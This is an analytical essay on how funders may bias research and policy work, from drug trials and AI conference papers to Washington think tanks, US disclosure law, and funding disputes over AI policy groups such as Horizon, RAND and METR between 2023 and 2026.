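Reports that a company funds on rules affecting its profits are probably at least as biased as cost-effectiveness studies of drugs. This is an extrapolation, but the incentives are similar and the policy reports use looser methods. On most questions, foundations worried about AI risk are more like the donors behind the multiplier studies, but when research threatens their whole purpose, they are more like a central bank evaluating its own policy.

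### What gets studied

Oostrom cites an estimate that industry pays for about 70 percent of clinical trials, so companies largely decide which drugs are compared with each other. They run some of these trials more to increase sales than to learn something new. Merck ran one to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than an older drug, and Merck's chief scientist classed the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

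As in the model of industrial selection, a company can increase the amount of research on its topic without changing anyone's interests. The important question is whether the money added research or drew people away from other work, and none of the comparisons below shows which happened.

In AI research, the measured differences in subject matter are small. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analyzes about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences, using their acknowledgments to identify funding. Companies funded about 10 percent of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Company-funded papers made 77 percent of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 percent for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72 percent for papers with no declared funding. Company-funded papers also cited one another more than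 average, but the other two groups did so to an even greater degree, so the insularity in the title is not unique to company-funded research.

The gap in citations is much bigger. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, the median paper with other funding 44, and the median unfunded paper 10. Some of this gap is surely due to selection, since companies can hire and fund the strongest researchers. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, by Leuz, Malani and colleagues, found that medical papers with disclosed industry ties also get more citations, and that the advantage shrinks but does not disappear after adjusting for the quality of the authors and articles. The AI comparison does not adjust for quality, and its data stop in 2022, before companies released most of today's AI products.

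*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers subjects closer to those of AI policy organizations. It compares 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. Only university researchers still paid attention to ethics and bias. But the two groups differed little on high-stakes uses after release, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, which were the subject of 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers.

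A difference of two points suggests that company priorities are not the main reason for the neglect. University researchers may avoid these subjects because they can't get data on how people use the products, which is itself a form of dependence on companies. The comparison is also between employers rather than funders, and some of the university researchers may have had company grants. The list of high-stakes subjects includes no catastrophic risks, such as an AI-designed pathogen, so a foundation worried about catastrophe would have chosen different subjects and might have found a different gap.

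Social media research provides the strongest sign of a skewed agenda. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by the journal's disclosure policy. Company ties were unusually common in papers on why people share misinformation and uncommon in papers on how platforms behave. In the other three subject areas, including mental health, ties were about as common as expected by chance.

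This pattern would appear if companies preferred research that blames users over research that blames products. Bak-Coleman had already raised this worry in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, so he was testing his own idea. He and his colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether ties change what scientists study or whether companies pick scientists who already study those topics. Some of the ties are also weak. A paper counts as having a tie if one author recently co-wrote something with a Microsoft employee, even if the new paper is about a different company's platform.

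### Ties that nobody declares

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent showed any tie in the published text. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the journal's policy seemed to cover. The true figures are probably higher, because when the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

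Language-processing research, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, has a similar problem. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28 percent of 58,687 papers had at least one author with a company affiliation, and that the share rose to more than a third in 2024. The field's main association did not require authors to state conflicts of interest. Gnewuch and Ruas used acknowledgments instead and found company funding in only 11 percent of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2022, so estimates of industry involvement depend heavily on what counts as a tie.

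Undeclared ties make sponsorship bias look smaller than it is. Suppose that 70 percent of papers with company ties favor companies and 50 percent of independent papers do. If 42 percent of the papers labeled independent actually have ties, then about 58 percent of the papers labeled independent will favor companies, and a researcher who trusts the labels will measure a gap of about 12 points instead of 20.

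### How to run the comparison for AI policy

These studies all use trials, journal articles or conference papers, and none measures bias in the reports of think tanks or AI policy institutes. Barrios and colleagues treat biased policy work as well documented, but the evidence they cite consists of individual cases. In one, internal Shell emails showed that the company's funding of a lab at Imperial College London was part of a communications plan to support a role for gas.

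A study of AI policy research could borrow Oostrom's main idea by comparing reports on the same question. Researchers would choose a few questions on which many organizations have published, such as chip export limits or licensing for AI developers, and collect every report on each. Before reading the reports, they would record which answer each ultimate donor would prefer. Coders who couldn't see the organization's name would then score each report's conclusion, its main assumptions, and whether the conclusion goes beyond the analysis. Scoring the assumptions separately would show whether sponsored reports consistently choose defensible assumptions that favor the donor's preferred answer.

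To separate influence from selection, researchers could score authors' earlier writing, much as Asatryan and colleagues surveyed economists about their views. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, and the same comparison could be made at an institute that gains or loses a major donor. RAND would be a good place to test differences within one organization, since government clients pay for some of its work and donors for the rest.

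The same reports could show whether funding affects which questions institutes study. A researcher could list the questions that legislators asked about AI in hearings, count how many reports addressed each, and check whether the neglected questions are those that no large donor cares about. Institutes brief legislators and their staff, which can influence the questions asked, so the list should come from hearings held before the main donors entered the field.

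The hardest part of such a study would be finding enough reports. If 50 percent of independent reports and 58 percent of sponsored ones favored the sponsor's side, as in the medical average, the study would need about 600 reports in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were as large as in cost-effectiveness studies, it would need about 115 in each group. Both numbers would be higher in practice because reports from the same institute tend to resemble each other. A first study could therefore detect a large bias but would probably miss a moderate one. It would also miss drafts that institutes never published, unless the institutes agreed to register projects at the start.

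## Funding controversies and disclosure rules at established think tanks

Nobody has yet measured sponsorship bias across think tank reports, so critics argue mostly from individual cases. In any one case, the donor may have given an instruction, staff may have guessed what the donor wanted, or there may be only an appearance of influence. Three of the best-known Washington cases, from 2014, 2017 and 2022, show how hard it can be to tell which of these is true.

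### Foreign governments and Washington think tanks, 2014

*Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* (Lipton, Williams and Confessore, 2014), a New York Times investigation, found that at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and officials gave or promised at least $92 million to 28 American research organizations between 2011 and 2014. Norway alone committed at least $24 million.

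The best-documented grant went to the Center for Global Development, which studies how to reduce global poverty. Norway's foreign ministry agreed in 2013 to pay it $5 million. Besides research on tropical forests, the ministry wanted the center to persuade American officials to double US spending on forest protection to $500 million a year, a goal set out in the project documents. The center credited Norway's money with helping it arrange a meeting at the Treasury. When reporters showed its chief operating officer dozens of pages of emails with Norwegian officials, he promised to consult a lawyer.

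This case comes closer than any of the others to a written instruction, but the Center for Global Development held these views before Norway paid it. Its reply, *CGD Statement on New York Times Story on Think Tank Funding* (2014), points to a forest-monitoring tool from 2009 and a 2010 book arguing that aid should pay for results, the idea behind the international forest program. It also says that donors have no role in the center's findings. Devpolicy Blog's *Think tanks peddle influence to foreign powers* adds that the center consistently gave Norway very low marks on key parts of its index of rich countries' development policies. The documents are strong evidence that Norway paid for lobbying, but weak evidence that it paid for an opinion. Norway probably found scholars who already agreed with it and paid them to press their case harder.

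The investigation found something closer to an agenda effect at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Its president, John Hamre, recalled not knowing what the "High North" was when Norway invited him to a presentation on the Arctic. Norway then began paying for an Arctic program at CSIS, and in a 2013 report the program's scholars urged the US to increase its military presence in the region, as Norway wanted. CSIS might not have had an Arctic program without Norway's money, though nothing suggests that Norway dictated the report.

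The evidence about Qatar is less clear. Qatar, the largest foreign donor to the Brookings Institution, agreed in 2013 to give it $14.8 million over four years, partly for a Brookings center in Doha. Saleem Ali, a former visiting fellow there, said he learned in his job interview that he could not criticize the Qatari government in his papers. Brookings replied that the Doha center had published criticism of Qatar's education reforms and of its support for militants in Syria. Both accounts could be true if an unwritten rule discouraged some scholars more than others.

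Another Brookings scholar, speaking anonymously, described how a donor with apparent ties to the Turkish government had suspended its support after a colleague criticized Turkey. "It is the self-censorship that really affects us over time," the scholar said.

Michele Dunne, who ran the Atlantic Council's Middle East center, urged the Senate in 2013 to suspend military aid to Egypt. Bahaa Hariri, whose donation had created the center, phoned the council to complain, and Dunne left four months later. The council's chief executive said that he had never acted on Hariri's behalf to change her positions, and that she left partly because she preferred research to management. Dunne declined to comment. The reporters had only this sequence of events, which is consistent with donor pressure but also with an ordinary job change.

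Brookings accused the Times of "major omissions, distortions, and errors", according to KQED's *U.S. Think Tanks Influenced by Foreign Governments?* (2014). CSIS responded to the reporters' questions by releasing a list of 13 government donors, without the amounts they gave. The Center for Global Development began reviewing its procedures. In January 2015 the House of Representatives began requiring witnesses from outside government to disclose money from foreign governments.

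### New America and Google, 2017

New America, a think tank with more than 200 employees, had received more than $21 million from Google, Eric Schmidt (the executive chairman of Google's parent company), and his family's foundation. Santa Clara University's *A Debate About Google and Its Critics* quotes that figure from the New York Times, which first reported the controversy. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran New America's Open Markets program, posted a statement praising the European Commission for fining Google $2.7 billion and calling for more antitrust action against the company.

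The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later without explanation, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, a summary of the Times report. Schmidt had told Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, that he was displeased. A couple of days later she summoned Lynn and told him by email that it was time for his team and New America to "part ways".

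Slaughter called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for New America's break with Open Markets "absolutely false". In a statement from New America (2017), she said that Open Markets had worked there for more than ten years and that its position was "not news to Google". Morris (2017) reports in *Fired Google Critic Says Monopoly Power Puts 'All Society at Risk'* that New America said it dismissed Lynn because he was not a team player. In emails to his superiors, Lynn blamed pressure from Google. New America released only Slaughter's side of the correspondence, but The Intercept (2017) obtained Lynn's replies.

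Ten years of tolerance is good evidence that Google had not simply been dictating what New America published. It is weaker evidence that New America did not act in anticipation of Google's displeasure, because a multibillion-dollar fine had made Lynn's views more damaging to Google, and some staff worried that Google would stop its funding. The released emails also cover a dispute over an anti-monopoly conference that Lynn's team held in June 2016, so the trouble began a year before the fine. This timing fits both a chief executive tired of a difficult colleague and one worried about a donor. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with a program head who behaved as Lynn did without offending a donor.

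Lynn's team continued as an independent organization, the Open Markets Institute. Fortune (2017) reported that he hoped to influence candidates and voters before the 2018 midterm elections. Lynn could still speak publicly after the break, but a junior researcher who lost a job in the same way would probably not have attracted national coverage.

### John Allen and Qatar, 2022

John Allen, a retired Marine general, resigned as president of Brookings on June 12, 2022. Less than a week earlier, the Associated Press had reported court filings showing that the FBI had seized his electronic data. Federal investigators suspected him of illegally lobbying the US government for Qatar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brookings president resigns amid FBI foreign lobbying inquiry* (2022). They alleged that he had given agents a false account of events and used his Brookings email for the lobbying.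 A Brookings spokesperson told Responsible Statecraft that Allen had resigned so that the institution could pursue its mission "without distraction" (*Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar*, 2022).

Prosecutors did not charge Allen, and in January 2023 his lawyer said the Justice Department had closed the investigation. Brookings said it had stopped taking Qatari money before he resigned.

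The allegations concerned Allen's own conduct, not Brookings' research or the terms of Qatar's gifts, so they show only an appearance of influence on the institution's work. That appearance was still damaging because Qatar had been Brookings' largest foreign donor and Ali's account was already public. A think tank can appear less independent even if its research is unaffected.

### What cases can show

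These cases became public because a donor complained, a scholar quarreled with his employer, or the FBI opened an inquiry. Such cases can prove that a form of influence exists, especially when there are documents, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

Public controversies can be a poor guide to donor influence. Suppose donors' wishes shape the work at 10 of 100 institutes, and three of those 10 have public disputes about it. If three of the other 90 have disputes that look the same from outside, reporters would find six cases, half of them misleading, and miss seven of the 10 institutes where donors shape the work.

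Funder influence is hardest to detect when researchers avoid work they expect a funder to dislike, because a paper that nobody proposes causes no dispute. Lynn's case arose because he had already published his statement. A colleague who chose not to write a similar one would have left no emails for reporters to obtain.

Known cases also cluster where records are available. The Times investigation documents Norway's role best because the country's open-records law let reporters read grant documents. For Qatar, they relied more on former staff and a statement on a ministry's website. Norway may look like the most demanding donor only because it is the most open. Coefficient Giving's published grants have a similar effect in AI policy.

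### What American law makes public

Most US charities must file an annual tax return, Form 990, and list their larger contributors on an attachment called Schedule B. The public can see the amounts but not the names, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). Private foundations must reveal their contributors. They also report the grants they make, so anyone can trace a foundation's gift to a think tank through the foundation's return. Nobody can trace a direct gift from a company or an individual this way.

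Congress is considering a limited change to disclosure rules, the Foreign Funding Transparency Act. The House Ways and Means Committee voted 23 to 18 for the bill in July 2026, and it went to the full House in August. The bill would require larger tax-exempt organizations to report their total contributions from foreign nationals, with a separate figure for each "country of concern", according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9772* (2026). They would not have to name donors. A grant from Norway or a personal gift from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, would appear only as part of the total, and a gift from Google would not be included.

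The House's Truth in Testimony rule for witnesses dates from 1997 and at first covered only federal grants and contracts. Witnesses must now disclose any federal or foreign-government money related to the hearing's subject that they, or any organization they represent, received in the past three years. They must also say whether they are fiduciaries, such as directors or advisers, of an organization with an interest in the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

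Witnesses decide for themselves whether they represent an organization. The New Republic (2021) counted 70 House witnesses in the first eight months of 2021 from think tanks that had received foreign funding. Of these, only 14 testified on behalf of their organization, and 29 disclosed any relevant funding. Anne-Marie Slaughter of New America testified on diplomacy and said she represented only herself, although New America had reported more than $4 million from the State Department. After the reporter contacted New America, it called the omission an oversight and asked the committee to update her form.

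One of the reasonable explanations came from an Atlantic Council spokesman, who said that the council takes no institutional position on policy, so its staff cannot represent one. That is a good reason for scholars to speak for themselves, but it doesn't explain why the form should omit their employer's donors. The House could ask all witnesses about their employer's funding, whomever they speak for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2026) still offered the choice between "self" and "organization" in March 2026.

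These disclosure rules cover little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the Larch Institute gets 70 percent of its $1 million budget from a foundation and smaller sums from a federal agency and a chip maker. Its director then testifies on export limits, the subject of a study that the agency paid for.

| Where an official might look | Foundation | Federal agency | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
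| Larch's public tax return | Amount, no name | Part of a revenue total | Amount, no name |
| The foundation's tax return | Name and amount | Nothing | Nothing |
| House form, if she speaks for Larch | Nothing | Name and amount | Nothing |
| House form, if she speaks for herself | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The chip maker has the clearest stake in the hearing, but the witness's disclosure does not name it. When the House was considering the 2015 change, Transparify, a group that rates think tanks on financial openness, objected that a rule limited to foreign governments would miss foreign companies and oligarchs. The objection applies equally to American companies and foundations. Since 2018 the House Armed Services Committee has gone further than the House rule by asking witnesses about payments from any organization, public or private, with a material interest in the subject. The Senate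 had no disclosure rule for witnesses as of 2021.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which carries heavier penalties, requires people paid by foreign governments to influence American policy to register with the Justice Department. Three lawyers told the Times in 2014 that Brookings and the Center for Global Development appeared to have done work for Norway that required registration, though Brookings' general counsel disagreed. Read literally, the law could cover think tanks, universities and many ordinary businesses, according to Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026).

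In July 2024 prosecutors used the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) to indict Sue Mi Terry, a think tank scholar and former CIA analyst, for allegedly promoting policies in articles and media appearances at the direction of a South Korean intelligence officer. She contests the charges. In February 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the indictment (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*). The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union argue that the law's vague terms could cover journalists and nonprofits with ordinary foreign ties. Their concern is reasonable, because a think tank that can't tell which grants require registration may avoid foreign partners altogether.

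In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule with many, but not all, of the changes to its regulations under the law that it had proposed in January 2025. It expected the rule to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms use. The law does not apply to American donors, who supply most of the money for US AI policy research.

### Ratings, trackers and a European comparison

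Voluntary disclosure fills some of these gaps. In May 2014 Transparify gave its top score, five stars, to only two American think tanks. One was the Center for Global Development, according to the center's blog post *★ ★ ★ ★ ★ for Transparency* (2014). The center listed every grant above 1 percent of its budget, including Norway's, so the rating was fair. But the list didn't show that Norway's grant came with a lobbying target, which the Times revealed four months later.

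The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, launched a public tracker of think tank funding in 2025. *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), an On Think Tanks article by a co-author of the accompanying study, reports that 18 of the 50 leading US foreign policy think tanks disclosed nothing about their donors. The largest group disclosed only part of the information, for example by leaving out amounts, so at most 13 were fully open.

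In March 2026 Quincy expanded the tracker to 75 think tanks and found that about 40 percent disclosed no donors. The others reported more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) suggests that this money might explain why so many think tanks supported the war with Iran. The tracker is poor evidence for that claim because several of the supporters Quincy names disclose no donors, so nobody can check whether they took such money. Think tanks may also have attracted contractors' money because they were already hawkish.

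The tracker's main weakness for AI policy is that it covers foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors but leaves out foundations and most technology companies. Google's gifts to New America and Coefficient Giving's grants to CSET would not appear in it.

In Norway, a citizen or reporter can request a ministry's grant documents, including its correspondence with a foreign think tank, so the public can learn a grant's terms even when the recipient doesn't publish them. American charity rules require disclosure of donors' names and amounts at most, and often not even that. Open-records laws in both countries don't cover private donors, so a law like Norway's would reveal nothing about grants from Google or Good Ventures.

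Think tanks' own disclosure practices also differ by region. On Think Tanks' 2025 survey found that 35 percent of North American respondents disclosed their funding, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa. The article also recommends Europe as a model. The survey covers only think tanks that chose to answer, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap.

### Whether disclosure is enough

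Jackie Speier, the congresswoman who proposed the 2015 House rule, said that a witness's funding might not distort the testimony, but that members should know about it so that they can judge. Some people go further and argue that outsiders should ask think tanks only for disclosure. In their view, officials who know who paid for a report can decide how much to discount it, and nobody has to rule on which donors are acceptable.

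Disclosure rules also have an advantage over a ban on company money, which can make an institute more dependent on its main philanthropic funder. If Larch refused the chip maker's $100,000 to protect its reputation, the foundation's share of its budget would rise from 70 to 78 percent. Under a disclosure rule, Larch could take both gifts.

One objection is that few people read disclosures. Nobody seems to have counted how many officials do, but the House's record-keeping suggests that its committees don't rely on them much. Over eight months in 2021, the Financial Services Committee failed to post the forms of 65 witnesses, and a staff member blamed a technical glitch when a reporter asked. Disclosure can still work if its few readers are reporters, rival researchers or opposing staff who tell everyone else. It would work better if a report's first page named the largest donor and its share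 of the budget, because more officials would see that than a list on a website.

Disclosure also doesn't show which research went unfunded. An official could learn from Larch's donor list that a foundation supplies most of its money, but not that Larch dropped a study of AI in hospitals because nobody would fund it. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who studied think tank research on nuclear weapons, concluded that the most generous funders influence "which questions are asked and which expert milieus are enabled to thrive". An official could correctly discount every report for its funders' influence and still never hear from the institute that closed. Disclosure by a whole field would help more, because researchers could add up the grants and see which subjects have no funder.

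A third objection is that disclosure may encourage bias, because authors who have warned their readers feel freer to please the donor. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports this effect in a laboratory experiment, where paid advisers skewed their estimates only when their clients knew about the conflict of interest. The advisers were guessing the value of coins in jars for small sums, so the result may not apply to researchers who sign their work and expect critics to read it.

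What think tanks disclose matters as much as whether they disclose anything. The Center for Global Development named its donor, but the important information was in the grant agreement. Publishing such agreements, with private details removed, would expose explicit instructions and probably discourage donors from writing them. It would do much less to stop directors from guessing what a funder wants and acting on it without being told.

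## Funding disputes over AI policy groups, 2023 to 2026

AI policy groups have faced much the same accusations as older Washington think tanks. Their critics include academics who study discrimination by AI systems, Republican politicians, AI companies and Trump administration officials. In most of these disputes the funding is fairly easy to trace, but the critics have had far more trouble showing that it changed anyone's work.

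### Horizon's fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Coefficient Giving was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute. The fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

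The fellowships were legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight still called them a conflict of interest, because the fellows were working on issues in which their funder had a stake. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". The criticism rested on Coefficient Giving's ties to two AI companies. Coefficient Giving had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a Coefficient Giving program officer, sat on Anthropic's board, and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president.

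These ties are good evidence of a close social circle but weak evidence of a financial motive. Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. It was also unclear whom licensing would help. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought it would entrench the few companies able to comply. Coefficient Giving's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the rules would burden only developers of the most powerful models, giving smaller rivals an advantage. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while an Anthropic co-founder had opposed it as "picking winners".

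Raji also feared that talk of human extinction would draw attention away from discrimination, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shared that fear. He argued that Congress has so little time for technology that it may act on AI only once. RAND's spokesman said that analysts can discuss catastrophic and present risks together. That is true of analysts, but it doesn't address how much legislators can take in.

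Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer fellows to particular offices. The senators' staff also played down the fellows' influence. Heinrich's office said his fellow worked under senior aides, and Young's said his worked mostly on a biotechnology commission. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Coefficient Giving told applicants that the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and that candidates did not need any particular worldview. Applicants were therefore not required to believe in long-term AI risk, though doing so may have helped them at the start.

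Levine would not say how much Coefficient Giving had spent on the fellows since an initial grant of nearly $3 million, but Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2023 lists $11.84 million for Horizon.

Two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* raised the issue again, this time over limits on selling advanced chips to China. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had worked in support of export controls. Senator Jim Banks hosted another and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign buyers. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many national security conservatives favor such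 controls anyway, so a Republican senator's bill is very weak evidence of a fellow's influence.

The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some. An unnamed person close to Horizon told the paper that some fellows doubt the movement's ideas and have published essays against heavy regulation. This fits Zwetsloot's account better than a covert lobbying campaign. It is weaker evidence about a funder's influence on the agenda, since fellows who disagree about AI may still all be working on subjects the funder cares about.

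### RAND, the executive order and the planned grant

RAND received $5.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2023 for work on AI risk and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Politico. Good Ventures' tax return for the year to June 2023 lists only $10.5 million for RAND. Foundations often pay grants in installments, which probably explains the difference. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he chose. That September he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board.

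In the same month as the first grant, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a proposal for licensing AI developers to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report", that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott wanted it private because it was unfinished, and that RAND's rules stop funders from influencing its analysis. Those rules apply to what RAND publishes. A draft shared privately with staffers gets neither RAND's review nor outside criticism, yet it can influence a bill more than a finished report would.

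In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND's role in the AI executive order that President Biden signed on October 30. Just before the signing, Matheny had told RAND staff that their analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

RAND's influence here looks well documented, but Coefficient Giving's is less so. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, so officials knew them and might have consulted them regardless of who funded RAND. The money may still have mattered by giving RAND more people with time to answer the government's questions about AI, while other institutes with different concerns had no such grant.

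Politico reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI safety institute, intended to fund research at RAND. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, objecting that it had announced no open competition and that much AI safety research lacked solid evidence. The objection about competition was reasonable even for people who trust RAND. An open competition would have protected other applicants, and it would also have protected RAND from the suspicion that it won the award through its connections.

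### A senator's letter and a company's subpoenas

In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, concerned that Europeans were shaping American AI policy, asked the attorney general whether the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should have registered as a foreign agent. GovAI's funding makes this an odd accusation, because most of its money had come from Coefficient Giving, which draws on an American fortune, rather than from a foreign government.

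In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion into a business, the company used the lawsuit to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. It wanted to know who funded them and whether Musk was behind their campaigns. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth-led AI policy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home and that it demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, so it was fair to ask about its funding. Encode said that Musk did not fund it.

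OpenAI had some grounds for asking about its critics' funding. A company sued by a rival has good reason to find out whether supposedly separate critics share a funder, and voluntary disclosure often doesn't settle that. But OpenAI also asked for messages with legislators about a bill, which have little to do with funding. Even a group with nothing to hide has to hire a lawyer to answer such requests. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, said that insurers then refused to cover it because of the dispute.

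### Company money and Eric Schmidt's

Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out in 2023 that other organizations pay for fellows in Congress, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Two months later Politico reported that AAAS was placing a special group of AI fellows in Congress with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and NVIDIA. Stretton's objection to Horizon applies more directly to this program, since these companies could gain or lose money from the laws that the fellows were helping to write. AAAS had some protection because it chose the fellows and had a long record of running fellowships, so its reputation did not depend on one AI program. In 2023 Horizon could say that it chose its fellows, but not that its reputation was similarly independent.

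Venkatasubramanian compared Coefficient Giving's network to the one Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had built in Washington. In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt's charity was helping pay the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials, many of them through the Federation of American Scientists. Schmidt was also investing in AI companies. He is hard to place in a debate between safety donors and industry donors because he joined the same 2021 investment in Anthropic as Moskovitz, and his foundation, Schmidt Sciences, now supports several AI safety groups.

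Opponents of AI regulation also have large donors, some of them anonymous. Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates opposed to strict AI rules, must name its donors, who include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its sister organization, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign in 2025. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors. Neither does Public First Action, a safety advocacy group, but Anthropic's support for it is known because the company disclosed it.

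Groups that campaign for safeguards have also faced questions about who is behind them. In May 2026, Humans First, a conservative campaign, sent President Trump a letter asking him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Steve Bannon. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, effective altruists were involved in the campaign's origins, and some Trump allies wondered if it was "astroturf", a front that hides rich backers behind a grassroots image. The signatories could sincerely support the letter even if the campaign does have hidden backers.

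### METR and Anthropic's shareholders

The largest dispute began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development. He proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and named METR as an example of such a team. METR is a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers might lose control of them. Critics quickly argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to judge the company.

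The accusation that spread on social media came from Kevin Bass on September 14. Bass (2026) described an "audit" of Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. He claimed that Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, that Good Ventures funds most of the groups that warn about AI, and that METR therefore can't risk hurting Anthropic. Public records support some of his main claims better than others.

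| Bass's claim | What public records support |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures holds over $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, most of its portfolio | Its latest public tax return predates the transfer of the shares, and the couple has not named the nonprofit that got them |
| The shares were worth $500 million about 16 months earlier | Plausible, since Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion in November 2026 |
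| Good Ventures is the overwhelming funder of the groups around METR | True of many AI safety groups, but METR's list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR reports taking no money from AI companies, though it uses free computing credits from them |

Good Ventures had total assets of $7.94 billion in mid-2024, according to ProPublica. If those assets kept their value and $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares were added to them, the shares would make up 49 percent of the portfolio. Bass's "majority" could therefore be roughly right, but only if Good Ventures is the nonprofit in question.

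His argument is weakest where it links Good Ventures to METR. In 2022 Coefficient Giving recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which then included METR. METR's current list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding program run by TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. The list ends with "many others", so METR could still be getting money from the couple even though Coefficient Giving isn't named.

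Some money from Anthropic's shareholders probably does reach METR. METR receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz supplied 46 percent of that fund's main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, who supplied the rest, led the 2021 investment in Anthropic. METR also thanks individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and GIC (2026), the Singaporean state investor, lists Jane Street among the significant investors in an Anthropic funding round in May 2026. Bass missed these routes and cited one with less documentation.

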